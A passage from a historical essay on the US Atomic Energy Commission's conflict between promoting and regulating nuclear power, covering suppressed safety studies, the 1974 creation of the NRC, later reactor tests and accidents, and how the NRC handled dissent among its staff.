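Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, became chairman of the AEC in February 1973. That year she moved safety research on water reactors from Milton Shaw's division to a new Division of Reactor Safety Research under Herbert Kouts, a physicist from Brookhaven. Shaw then left the agency.

Kouts had chaired the ACRS in 1964, when the committee was openly dissatisfied with the AEC's safety research. Walker quotes one member who told his colleagues that much of the programme was a "man-sized boondoggle". Another, Theos Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it was about ten years behind the times. The committee particularly doubted experiments at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven in which researchers melted fuel samples of no more than thirty grams to see how radioactive material escaped. A large power reactor holds roughly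 100 tonnes of uranium, more than three million times as much. Kouts had warned Seaborg that safety equipment had to be "extraordinarily reliable" if it was to justify building reactors closer to towns.

Ray therefore gave the research to someone who knew the regulators' complaints and was not responsible for building a breeder reactor. The regulatory staff could expect a more sympathetic hearing, but the new division still belonged to the side of the AEC that developed nuclear power, so the staff still did not control the experiments they needed.

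Ray also wanted to restore confidence in nuclear power. She called WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and refuting it became a priority. The AEC was relying on a new study of accident risks led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Better research could serve both of Ray's aims by making plants safer and reassuring people. The aims would have conflicted only if the research had produced unfavorable results, as it had in Idaho in 1970.

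### The *New York Times* reads the files

On 10 November 1974 the *New York Times* published David Burnham's article "A.E.C. Files Show Effort to Conceal Safety Perils". Burnham reported that for at least ten years the AEC had repeatedly tried to suppress studies in which its own scientists questioned reactor safety equipment or found reactors more dangerous than officials admitted. The WASH-740 update was a leading example.

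The charge was right about the update, and it also fits the warning about melted cores that the commissioners persuaded the ACRS not to send in 1966. It is less fair of the whole decade. The AEC had quietly published the Ergen report and had released thousands of pages of internal criticism for the cooling hearings. Newspapers reported the failed Idaho tests about three months after the researchers did. The update was not a new discovery either, since the AEC had released its files the year before, but Burnham put the separate episodes together for a national audience.

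The next day, Ruth Caplan (1974) wrote to Manning Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation. She lived about eight miles from the Nine Mile Point plant on Lake Ontario and was president of a local group, Ecology Action of Oswego. She understood from the article that the AEC had suppressed the study because it would have harmed plans for the reactors at Nine Mile Point and Oyster Creek. Both projects were under way in 1965, but according to Walker, the officials' motives went well beyond these two plants.

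Caplan wanted the AEC to hold public hearings near Oswego on the revised study before it gave the first Nine Mile Point reactor a permanent licence or let the company build a second. She wanted the hearings to discuss the consequences of an accident, which the AEC had excluded from both its licensing cases and its national hearing on emergency cooling. She also asked the AEC to withdraw the provisional licence of the neighbouring FitzPatrick plant. "We don't want to be sacrificed to the needs of the power industry," she wrote. She acknowledged that the AEC did not usually reopen settled questions, but argued that it had to do so here because it had suppressed evidence.

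### An energy law that also split the regulators

Burnham's article came too late to influence the breakup of the AEC, because President Gerald Ford had signed the Energy Reorganization Act thirty days earlier, on 11 October 1974.

The AEC's dual role had drawn criticism for several years. In October 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the nuclear industry that the agency's job was to develop new technology and then to act as "a referee serving the public interest". He said it would not solve the companies' commercial problems or argue their case to the public. Three months later a group of conservationists asked a court to split the AEC. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* (Davis, 2019) reprints part of a 1973 draft in which the AEC listed its dual role among the unresolved controversies over nuclear power. The AEC also quoted the head of a wildlife organisation, who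 complained that the plaintiffs had not worked out what would happen if they won.

Meanwhile the country was worried about oil. In February 1973 the Federation of American Scientists (1973) warned that imports could rise from 25 percent of American oil consumption to 55 percent by 1985, at a cost of more than $15 billion a year. It called for reorganising energy policy and discussed a widely mentioned plan to turn the AEC into an agency for all kinds of energy. A separate article in the same newsletter raised concerns about reactor safety.

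On 29 June 1973 President Nixon proposed creating an agency to develop all energy sources and leaving nuclear regulation to a separate commission. The AEC's leaders supported the separation. The Arab oil embargo against the United States began in October, too late to have prompted the proposal, but it made energy research much more urgent.

The 1974 act created two agencies, which took over on 19 January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration received the AEC's weapons work, laboratories and reactor development, along with research on coal, solar and geothermal energy from other parts of the government. The NRC, with five commissioners of its own, received the licensing and regulation of civilian reactors. The regulators were much the smaller part of the old agency. About 6,320 AEC employees went to the energy agency and 1,970 to the NRC, so the regulators made up

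1,970 ÷ (1,970 + 6,320) ≈ 24 percent

of those transferred. But there had been only 540 of them in 1971. Most of their growth therefore came while they still belonged to the AEC, which needed more people to handle a flood of applications.

The act gave the NRC a research office, so the regulators could now commission experiments without asking the people who developed reactors. It also required the NRC to report abnormal events at nuclear plants to Congress every quarter, and company officials to notify the NRC of serious safety defects. These provisions directly addressed the control of research money and the withholding of bad news, which reorganisation alone might not have changed.

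Congress opened the act by declaring a need to develop all energy sources and make the country self-sufficient. It then declared that separating the AEC's regulatory work from its other functions was "in the public interest". *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 law journal article, describes the separation as an attempt to ease the conflict between regulating the industry and providing for it, because people thought the dual role had brought the regulators' outlook too close to the companies'.

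Alice Buck, who wrote a short official history of the AEC, put more weight on energy policy. She thought regulatory restrictions and environmental concerns did much to end the AEC, but that the recognition that one agency should not concentrate on a single technology mattered more. Buck worked in the history division of the Department of Energy, which eventually absorbed most of the AEC, and this may have affected her emphasis. The sequence of events largely supports her, since the oil crisis gave Congress a reason to act in 1974.

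Congress could have adopted the plan to broaden the AEC into an energy agency and kept the licensing staff in it. Energy policy explains the timing of the AEC's breakup, but Congress gave the regulators their own commission because of the conflict of interest.

### Was promotion to blame?

The split could solve the AEC's problems only if Congress was right that they came from having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. There is good evidence that promotion affected safety decisions. In 1956 Commissioner Harold Vance voted for the Fermi permit partly because waiting for proof of safety might delay an important programme. In 1971 the AEC issued its interim cooling criteria quickly because it had dozens of licences to decide. Walker and Wellock describe the agency's basic aim as protecting the public without imposing burdens that would hold back the industry. When officials disagreed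 about how much protection was enough, this aim always gave them a reason to choose the less expensive option.

The Harvard Crimson's *Bureaucratic Blindness* (1982) takes this argument too far. It reports that the physicist Edward Teller warned Congress in 1953 that a release of radioactive material in a city would be disastrous, and that the AEC largely ignored the danger for nearly twenty years. But the AEC at first relied heavily on keeping reactors away from towns, and in 1957 it published a study of such a release. The newspaper also credits the AEC with not approving a proposal by Consolidated Edison.

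The company had wanted to build a very large reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, across the river from Manhattan. The regulatory staff had serious doubts about it, and the company withdrew its application in January 1964 before the AEC reached a decision. Later that year the staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, partly because nobody could test the design for protecting it from an earthquake. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, abandoned the project.

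The AEC did not simply serve the utilities, or its staff would not have resisted these plants. Their caution is easier to reconcile with a wider commitment to nuclear power, because an accident in New York could have destroyed the industry. The duty to promote reactors gave officials a reason to be strict about the most exposed sites, even when it made them impatient with doubts about ordinary ones.

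Bodega Bay also makes it hard to divide the AEC into captured officials and independent advisers, because the ACRS was less demanding there than the regulatory staff. The staff's opposition irritated the committee, which argued that engineers could not test every new safety feature and had to rely on the laws of physics and "properly verified engineering principles". A year later the same committee warned about pressure vessels over the industry's objections. Its members did not depend on reactor sales for their living, which helps explain their independence, but they did not always take the more cautious position.

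### Secrecy and a friendly committee

Some critics traced the AEC's secrecy to its work on nuclear weapons. An agency that classified its most important work might easily come to treat information as its own property. Thomas Cochran, who criticised the government for withholding information, notes in *Secrecy and nuclear power* that Congress tried to change this in 1954. Congress recognised that civilian nuclear power needed public acceptance, and the new law called for scientific and technical information to circulate so that people could exchange ideas and criticism.

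Old habits of military secrecy help explain why the AEC asked Congress to keep the 1956 Fermi letter confidential, although it contained no military secrets. They do not explain why the company received a copy, or why Beck sent drafts of the update to the industry's trade association in 1965 while Congress received nothing. Military secrecy restricts information to people with official permission to see it, but in these cases the AEC shared information with companies that had an interest in the outcome and withheld it from people who might object.

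The Joint Committee made concealment easier when its leaders agreed with the AEC, but it did not guarantee it. In 1965 Chet Holifield approved a letter without damage figures, and no other committee had the authority to demand them. But in 1956 another member, Clinton Anderson, had forced the AEC to give up its confidentiality conditions, and in 1971 the committee released Seaborg's letter about the failed Idaho tests.

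The 1974 act left the Joint Committee in place, and Congress abolished it only in 1977. By then, officials and scientists with unwelcome findings could also take them to the House Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment. In April 1975 Representative Morris Udall opened its *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975) by asking whether the "often short-sighted behavior of Government institutions" was a prescription for trouble. The country had 53 nuclear plants running and expected to have 235 by 1985. The witnesses included the NRC's chairman, its research director Kouts, and Rasmussen, but also Ralph Nader, Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall. Another member, Alan Steelman, wrote that people needed to see what was known about nuclear power, good or bad, and had not yet seen it.

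### Compromise or deception?

Walker's explanation depends less on the AEC's legal duties. He argues that in 1965 the commissioners chose a course that met their short-term needs because no other course could win a "bureaucratic consensus" inside the agency. This explains well how the update shrank step by step to a two-page letter. Beck and John Palfrey had been the main supporters of publishing at least the general results. Once they accepted that the AEC would not publish them, they helped keep the work from the public.

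Compromise only partly explains why each version contained less than the last. The outcome also depended on who had to agree. The reactor developers could object at every stage and the companies could send comments, but nobody represented the people who lived near the plants. Walker's account of how the AEC reached its decision therefore needs the conflict of interest to explain the direction the decision took. His explanation also fits the research budget poorly. Shaw had a clear priority and the authority to pursue it, so he did not have to satisfy all sides when he moved money from water reactors to the breeder.

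Daniel Ford and other critics thought the AEC's behaviour was more deliberate. In Ford's account, the agency began to learn of alarming hazards in the late 1950s, pushed ahead with larger reactors anyway, and gambled that its scientists would solve the problems in time. James Ramey's call to the trade journal and Palfrey's reply to David Pesonen were certainly deceptive about the update. Even Walker, whose book the NRC sponsored, describes the AEC as "dissembling" about the study's existence.

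It is much harder to show that officials lied about how safe they believed reactors to be. They said in private, as in public, that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Seaborg's letter to Congress left out the figures, but it disclosed that an accident could be substantially worse than the 1957 study had estimated. The agency also paid for the experiments that produced the unfavorable results and put its own dissenters on the record in 1972, which an agency determined to hide every danger would be unlikely to do.

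The AEC openly issued construction permits before engineers had answered every safety question. According to Walker and Wellock, its officials knew this policy was debatable but saw no other way for the country to get reactors quickly. In 1956 the chairman of the ACRS, Rogers McCullough, told the Joint Committee that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC sometimes concealed how much competent people disagreed in those judgments.

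### Fear of the worst case

The AEC's defenders could give a more sympathetic explanation. Engineers did not know how likely a catastrophe was, and they expected opponents to quote the highest possible death toll without the assumptions behind it. This fear was realistic; Time magazine judged that the 1957 study's example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument, including Nader's.

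Fear of misuse also helps explain why the AEC withheld the update but published the Ergen report two years later. The Ergen report was long and technical, and it gave no death total that a newspaper could put in a headline. The AEC may also have had a more practical reason to publish it. The ACRS had held back its own warning letter while it waited for the task force, and it would have had every reason to send that letter if the AEC had withheld the report.

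However, the AEC also tried to keep the 1956 Fermi letter confidential, although it contained no casualty figures. Officials' honest uncertainty about whether emergency cooling would work is a weak defence of the research budget, because that uncertainty was a good reason to pay for experiments.

This fear would also have been hard to remove by reorganising the government. In 1972 Joseph Hendrie, a regulator, warned another regulator that rejecting a type of containment could mean the end of nuclear power. Neither of them sold reactors. Hendrie was worried about the plants that the AEC had already licensed and those it was reviewing. The NRC took over responsibility for both in January 1975, along with most of the people who had approved the licensed plants.

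## 1975 to today: What later studies, tests and accidents showed

When the NRC took over reactor regulation in January 1975, nobody knew how often a core was likely to melt, whether emergency cooling would work in a real reactor, or how many people a bad accident would kill. Engineers now know much more about all three, which helps show whether the AEC or its critics judged the dangers better. This later knowledge cannot settle whether the AEC was right to withhold documents, because its officials did not have it when they made those decisions.

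### Rasmussen counts the ways to fail

According to the American Nuclear Society, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for the WASH-740 update it had withheld, and the AEC refused but promised a completely new accident study. In early 1971 it planned to spend about $200,000 on the study, but the project eventually cost several million dollars and occupied nearly sixty experts under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They published a draft in August 1974 and the final *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

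Stephen Hanauer met Rasmussen in March 1972 and found his plan persuasive, but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates had differed enormously. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Hanauer told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

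Rasmussen relied on fault trees, diagrams that Bell Labs had adapted in 1962 for the American missile programme. An analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the parts failing if all of them must fail, and adds them if any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

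Suppose that a cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and both use the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000. The chance that the system fails is

(1/100 × 1/100) + 1/1,000 = 11/10,000,

or about one in 900. An analyst who forgot the shared power supply would get one in 10,000. Engineers call a fault that disables several devices at once a common-cause failure, and leaving such faults out is an easy way to reach a figure like General Electric's. A manufacturing defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

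The analyst then multiplies the result by how often the reactor needs the system. If a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and a large one once in 10,000, a small break without cooling would happen about once in 900,000 years, and a large one about once in nine million. The small break is the greater risk in this example because it is more common.

Rasmussen's team found that in real reactors, small breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that the cooling hearings had focused on. The team also found that a core melt was much more likely than most experts had assumed. The usual guess was one in a million per reactor-year, but the team estimated one in 17,000 in its draft and one in 20,000 in the final study.

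Rasmussen's team expected most core melts to kill few people or none. For an extreme accident, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, it estimated 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 illnesses and $14 billion in property damage. The team gave reasons to think such an accident very rare, but its estimates of the harm were close to the 1957 study's worst case for deaths and injuries, and to Brookhaven's unpublished 1965 estimate for property damage.

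### The NRC disowns the summary

AEC leaders had wanted the study to reassure people. The general manager hoped it would "bury" WASH-740, and Commissioner James Ramey joked that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. Ramey also added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks, which became the final study's executive summary. It estimated that a person's annual chance of dying in an accident at one of 100 reactors was about one in five billion, far below the risk from cars or aircraft. But Rasmussen's figure came from a calculation with large uncertainties, whereas insurers and governments had counted car and aircraft deaths for decades.

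A panel of the American Physical Society criticised the draft for counting only radiation received on the first day, which left out anyone who developed cancer after living for years on contaminated land. After congressional hearings in 1976, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. One member was Herbert Kouts, who had run the AEC's safety research while Rasmussen's team was working on the study.

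The Lewis group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound but that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its probabilities. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Hanauer's doubts had been reasonable, but the study was still worth doing because engineers learned from it where to look for weaknesses.

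The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's rate of one in 20,000 would predict about one severe core melt. Five large reactors have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's estimate did not cover Chernobyl's very different design and the three Fukushima reactors failed for the same reason. It does not prove him wrong, but it makes the old guess of one in a million very hard to believe.

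### LOFT finally loses its coolant

The Idaho test reactor LOFT ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test in December 1978, eight years after emergency water had missed the core in the semiscale experiments and five years after the AEC issued its final cooling rule. The 50-megawatt reactor's core was a little under half as long as a commercial reactor's. In three tests for the NRC, operators opened fast valves to simulate a complete break in a main inlet pipe.

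| Test | Heat output | Hottest cladding | How predictions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2, 9 December 1978 | 25 megawatts | 960°F (516°C) | Missed an early cooling of the whole core |
| L2-3, 12 May 1979 | 37 megawatts | 1,186°F (641°C) | Mostly 90 to 215°F too high |
| L2-5, 16 June 1982 | 36 megawatts | 1,479°F (804°C) | 1,488°F, but much earlier in the accident |

All three results were far below the legal limit of 2,200 degrees. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) also compared the second test with WREM, a set of programs that followed the pessimistic assumptions in the AEC's rule. WREM's predicted peak was about 1,035 degrees too high and slightly over the limit. The AEC had said in 1973 that its required method probably overstated temperatures by several hundred degrees, but the overstatement for this test was larger.

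The cladding stayed cool in the first two tests because of a surge of water through the core that the predictions had missed. As the escaping water began to boil at the break, less of it could get out, but the reactor's main pumps were still pushing water in. For a few seconds, more water entered the vessel than left it, and the surplus flowed up through the core and cooled the fuel. To see what would happen without this surge, researchers switched off the pumps within a second of the break in the third test and disconnected the flywheels that would have kept them turning. The cladding became almost 300 degrees hotter, but emergency water cooled the whole core within 65 seconds. Adams (1982), in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-5*, found that no fuel rods had burst.

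In the 1970 semiscale tests, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, found that only a small part of it escaped in the LOFT tests, and that the cooling worked even when researchers deliberately weakened it.

These results are strong evidence against the Union of Concerned Scientists' 1971 claim that emergency cooling was "likely to fail." They are consistent with the view of the regulators Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who had said that the AEC did not know how well the cooling would work. Modro and colleagues write that when LOFT began operating, the technology for understanding these accidents was "extremely limited" and the computer programs were too simple. Even the newer programs they reviewed in 1989 did not calculate the early cooling well. The AEC had licensed dozens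 of reactors before anyone measured the margin, which turned out to be large.

LOFT had limits. It represented pressurised-water reactors, so it revealed less about General Electric's boiling-water design. Its fuel had spent far less time in a reactor than most fuel in a power plant. The temperature sensors attached to the cladding also acted as small cooling fins, and some engineers suspected they had caused the early cooling. Separate experiments showed the cooling was real, although the sensors had lowered some of the measured temperatures.

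By 1988 the NRC had enough test results to give owners a second way to prove that they met the limits. They could keep using the old pessimistic method, or they could calculate the most likely outcome, estimate the uncertainty, and show with high probability (in practice 95 percent) that the core would stay within the limits. The new option depended on measuring a margin that, according to the ACRS in 1972, nobody had meaningfully measured. It also let some plants run at higher power by using part of the margin that LOFT had revealed.

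### A small leak at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, between the first and second LOFT tests, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down after a routine fault. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The emergency cooling started automatically, as designed. But the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow back within minutes, and nearly half of the core melted.

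The steel vessel held the melted fuel, and the containment survived a hydrogen burn. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, puts the largest dose to anyone outside the plant at about 0.1 rem, roughly a third of what an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

The Three Mile Island accident only partly tested the earlier disputes. The emergency pumps worked, and would probably have protected the core if the operators had left them running. The cooling hearings had dealt mostly with the largest possible pipe break, so neither the AEC nor its critics had paid much attention to this kind of accident. Rasmussen's team had considered it, and so had General Electric, which argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps. But General Electric also wanted the AEC to design containments on the assumption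 that emergency cooling would prevent serious core damage. The core at Three Mile Island was seriously damaged despite the emergency cooling system, and the containment protected the public.

A 1982 LOFT experiment showed that instruments could mislead operators. After the main part of the test, operators tried to control the water level by watching temperatures above the core. Parts of the core were short of cooling within 200 seconds, but the sensors did not detect this until about 370 seconds.

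Three Mile Island also supported William Cottrell's objection that the 1965 accident study overstated how much radioactive material would escape from damaged fuel. The core contained tens of millions of curies of radioactive iodine, but fewer than 20 curies reached the outside air, because water and surfaces inside the plant trapped almost all of it.

The accident could not show whether a melted core would break through a containment if nobody restored the cooling, because the operators restored it before the fuel got through the vessel.

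### Fukushima and the 1966 warning

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors lost cooling for many hours, and their cores melted. Heat and pressure inside the containments exceeded their design limits, and the containments leaked. Hydrogen escaped into the surrounding buildings and exploded. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

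The accident supports a 1966 draft letter by David Okrent and two other ACRS members, which warned that containment might not survive if a core melted and stayed uncooled. The AEC's commissioners did not claim that the letter's engineering was wrong when they asked the committee to hold it back. The accident does not show that emergency cooling fails in the way critics argued in 1972, because no large pipe had broken.

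The Fukushima accident is weaker support for Hanauer's 1972 proposal to stop accepting pressure-suppression containments. The damaged reactors had an early General Electric version of this design, and its small volume made the pressure and hydrogen harder to manage. But Hanauer had worried most about steam bypassing the water and valves sticking, whereas these containments failed after a long loss of cooling. A larger containment would have given the operators more time, but it might also have failed eventually.

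### Were the 1965 figures too high?

In 2012 the NRC published its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, which modelled severe accidents at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. Peach Bottom has the same type of containment as the damaged Fukushima reactors. The study found essentially no risk that radiation would kill anyone soon after the accidents it modelled, whereas Brookhaven had estimated up to 45,000 deaths.

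Most of the difference comes from what each team assumed. Brookhaven assumed a large hole in the containment and a large release of radioactive material. The NRC's researchers calculated how the fuel would melt, how much radioactive material would settle inside the plant, and when the containment would fail. In most of their cases, the containment took many hours to fail and only a small part of the radioactive material escaped. They also assumed that 99.5 percent of people within ten miles would evacuate. Radiation kills quickly only at very high doses, which few people would receive if they had already left.

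The two teams also asked different questions. Brookhaven looked for the worst accident that nobody could prove impossible, while the NRC left out most accidents it considered extremely rare. The NRC's researchers estimated that the added risk of fatal cancer for a person living nearby was millions of times smaller than the ordinary risk. But that estimate includes the small chance that an accident happens at all, while Brookhaven's figures are for an accident that has already begun.

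The officials who thought 45,000 deaths unrealistic were therefore probably right. Brookhaven's estimate of $17 billion in damage has held up much better. That is about $130 billion in 2016 dollars. That year, Japan's government expected to spend 13.5 trillion yen, or about $120 billion, on compensating people, cleaning up land around Fukushima and storing the waste. Three reactors melted down there rather than one, but the wind carried much of the radioactivity out to sea. A United Nations committee estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of the radioactive caesium in the three cores reached the air.

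An accident can cost as much as Brookhaven estimated while killing far fewer people. Brookhaven's damage estimate, which Seaborg left out of his 1965 letter to Congress, was therefore more reliable than its estimate of deaths.

### The cooling limits age

The AEC's 1973 limits of 2,200 degrees and 17 percent oxidation were still in force in 2026, but they suit the fuel of the early 1970s better than today's, which stays in the core longer. As the cladding slowly corrodes, it absorbs hydrogen, and research that the NRC began in 1997 showed that this hydrogen makes hot cladding turn brittle sooner. Oxygen from the fuel can also attack the cladding from the inside. According to the NRC, cladding that meets both limits may therefore not always stay ductile after emergency water reaches it. The AEC had corrected its rule for the cladding that Philip Rittenhouse tested at Oak Ridge, but brittleness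 within the limits became a problem again with fuel that had spent longer in a reactor.

A second problem, which nobody had foreseen in 1973, was that fuel could spill out of burst tubes. The AEC expected some tubes to swell and burst but assumed the fuel pellets would stay inside. In 2006 researchers in Norway heated a piece of fuel used well beyond the American limit, and a large amount spilled out through the burst. More than 40 percent of the fuel had turned almost to powder. The NRC does not think this is an immediate danger at the levels of use it now allows, but reactor owners want to use fuel for longer.

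The NRC has been slow to change the rule. Its researchers recommended new limits in 2008, and the staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2016. The commissioners returned it in April 2024 and asked for an approach that gave more weight to how likely each accident was. Meanwhile, the staff checks every year that operating plants are still safe.

In 2022 Ralph Meyer, who had worked on fuel research at the NRC, petitioned the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a simpler limit on burst fuel rods, 1 percent of the core after a small break and 10 percent after a large one. He pointed out that German reactors already had to meet this standard. Westinghouse, the fuel manufacturer Framatome and two industry groups opposed the petition. The NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) rejected it because the agency preferred a rule based on risk.

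The NRC proposed such a rule on 1 July 2026, as one of 17 measures in a package that Power Magazine called possibly the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. The proposal would let owners choose between the existing cooling rule and a new one. Under the new rule, they would have to account for the recent findings about brittle cladding, but the 2,200-degree limit would move from the regulation into guidance.

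The new rule would also treat the largest pipe breaks as too rare to be part of a plant's basic design. Owners would still have to show that they could cool the core after such a break, but they could use realistic calculations, count on ordinary equipment as well as specially qualified safety systems, and assume that outside power was still available and that no other equipment failed. The NRC expects that some plants could then run at higher power. It acknowledges that this could increase the risk of a radioactive release, and would require owners to show that any increase was small.

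The NRC decided which breaks were rare enough by starting from experts' estimates of the pipe size that would break once in 100,000 reactor-years, and then raised that size to allow for uncertainty. It has much better evidence than the AEC had in 1957, including decades of records on cracks and leaks, but no operating record is long enough to confirm such a low rate directly. Much of the relaxation proposed in 2026 would depend on the likelihood of a large break, which the AEC had kept out of its 1972 hearing.

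The staff sent the commissioners a similar rule in 2010, but the NRC (2016) dropped it while cutting lower-priority work. An executive order of May 2025, which directed the agency to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", helped bring the idea back. At the end of October 2026 the new version was still only a proposal. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order was a different one, which lets companies use test data from government reactor projects in their licence applications.

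## 1975-2026: Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Unlike the AEC, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so comparing how each agency treated its own dissenters helps show how much that duty mattered. The comparison is imperfect because many of the same regulators were still reviewing the same plants. The NRC's first well-known dissenter resigned when the agency was a year old.

### Robert Pollard resigns

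Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer, coordinated the NRC's licensing review of the third reactor at Indian Point. On 13 January 1976 he handed his resignation to his supervisor. Minutes later Mike Wallace of CBS told the NRC's chairman, William Anders, about the resignation during a filmed interview.

Pollard said that he could not "in conscience remain silent" about the dangers of nuclear power, according to *News, notes, & comment* (1976), a column in an engineers' newsletter. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that he called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen". Consolidated Edison's chairman, Charles Luce, answered that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. That record was poor evidence about a rare catastrophe. By the calculation the AEC's consultants used in 1965, twelve years without an accident show with 95 percent confidence only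 that the chance of one is below about 22 percent a year.

Pollard (1976) set out his technical case in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*. His first example was containment isolation, which means closing the pipes that pass through the containment wall to keep radioactivity from escaping through them. He started from the minimum requirements in the NRC's own regulations.

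The commissioners ordered one inquiry into the safety issues and another into how managers dealt with employees' views. But in a press release a week after the resignation, the NRC (1976) already said that other staff had examined and resolved every issue Pollard had raised so far. In March an NRC manager, William Dircks, told Representative Benjamin Gilman that the issues were "not new". He wrote that a special task group had found that each had been adequately considered, and that the agency had asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to examine them independently. He gave much the same answer about three engineers who had resigned from General Electric.

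The ACRS found no undue risk to the public in the issues that Pollard and other employees raised, but it thought some of them deserved a higher priority. The NRC therefore knew about the problems, but it may have been slow to deal with some of them.

### What the reviewers thought

By 1978 six NRC employees had publicly accused the agency of neglecting safety issues, restricting debate or punishing dissenters. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent the NRC's technical reviewers a questionnaire. *Nuclear Powerplant Licensing* (Staats, 1978) reported that almost 97 percent of them considered plant designs adequate or more cautious than necessary. A large majority also thought the NRC was failing to review some important safety items, or that deadlines limited their work.

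The NRC had transferred two of the dissenters, with the commissioners' approval, saying that technical arguments had become personal conflicts. A former licensing director said managers had considered the transfers six months to a year before the two went public. If so, the NRC did not move them for speaking publicly, but managers could still have been reacting to the same objections raised privately.

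The agency spent about 3,750 staff-days on the complaints, or some fifteen years of one person's work. It found that supervisors had been rating employees in secret, and it ended the practice. The licensing office set up a formal appeal route through each level of management to the commissioners and the ACRS. If an employee still disagreed, the objection could go into the public record.

GAO asked reviewers how free they felt before and after this change to take a safety disagreement past their supervisors. The percentages here exclude nine people who joined the agency later and so could not answer for the earlier period.

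| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very free, and encouraged | 10% | 22% |
| Free, without fear of adverse action | 29% | 29% |
| Free, but unsure that management wanted to hear | 43% | 41% |
| Not free | 18% | 8% |

The number of people who felt unable to speak fell from 27 to 13, most of them in three of the fifteen branches surveyed. People gave their "before" answers from memory, which may exaggerate the improvement. The new procedure did little for the largest group, who felt free to object but doubted that anyone wanted them to. But one branch chief used it to take an objection to the commissioners, and the NRC revised its proposed position until he agreed with it.

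### The Kemeny Commission finds the old outlook

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The investigators concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not made overall safety its main concern. The Kemeny Commission's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* stated that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's practices.

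The commission's staff also heard testimony that safety concerns did not get past middle management. This testimony is consistent with GAO's survey, because an engineer may feel free to report a problem to a supervisor who never passes it on.

When a problem affected several plants, the NRC called it "generic" and could license each plant without solving it, which made delay easy. The practice had a reasonable purpose, to avoid solving the same problem separately for every reactor, but it removed the deadline that a licence application would have imposed. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's attack on the NRC, reported that some "high priority" issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. It also cited a 1993 inspector general's report in which NRC inspectors described pressure not to find violations.

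Representative Jonathan Bingham blamed the staff, "most of whom are holdovers from the old AEC", at the hearing recorded in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). GAO put more of the blame on the commissioners, who it thought had failed to lead. It called the agency's first five years "slow, indecisive, and cautious" and considered a five-member commission a poor way to run an agency. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator inside the executive branch, but the NRC kept its five members. Bingham and Senator Gary Hart had doubted the proposal, and Hart wanted to keep the diversity of views that several commissioners could provide.

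According to all these explanations, removing the legal duty to promote reactors had not been enough. The NRC's staff still spent most of their time deciding whether companies could build and run reactors, and a manager who took up every objection would have fallen behind.

### Three ways to object

NRC employees now have three main channels for disagreement, one informal and two formal. Under the informal one, the NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015), they can take a concern to managers outside their normal chain of command. The agency revised its programme for differing views in March 2026 to shorten each case, so some of the steps it set in 2020 and 2023 may have changed.

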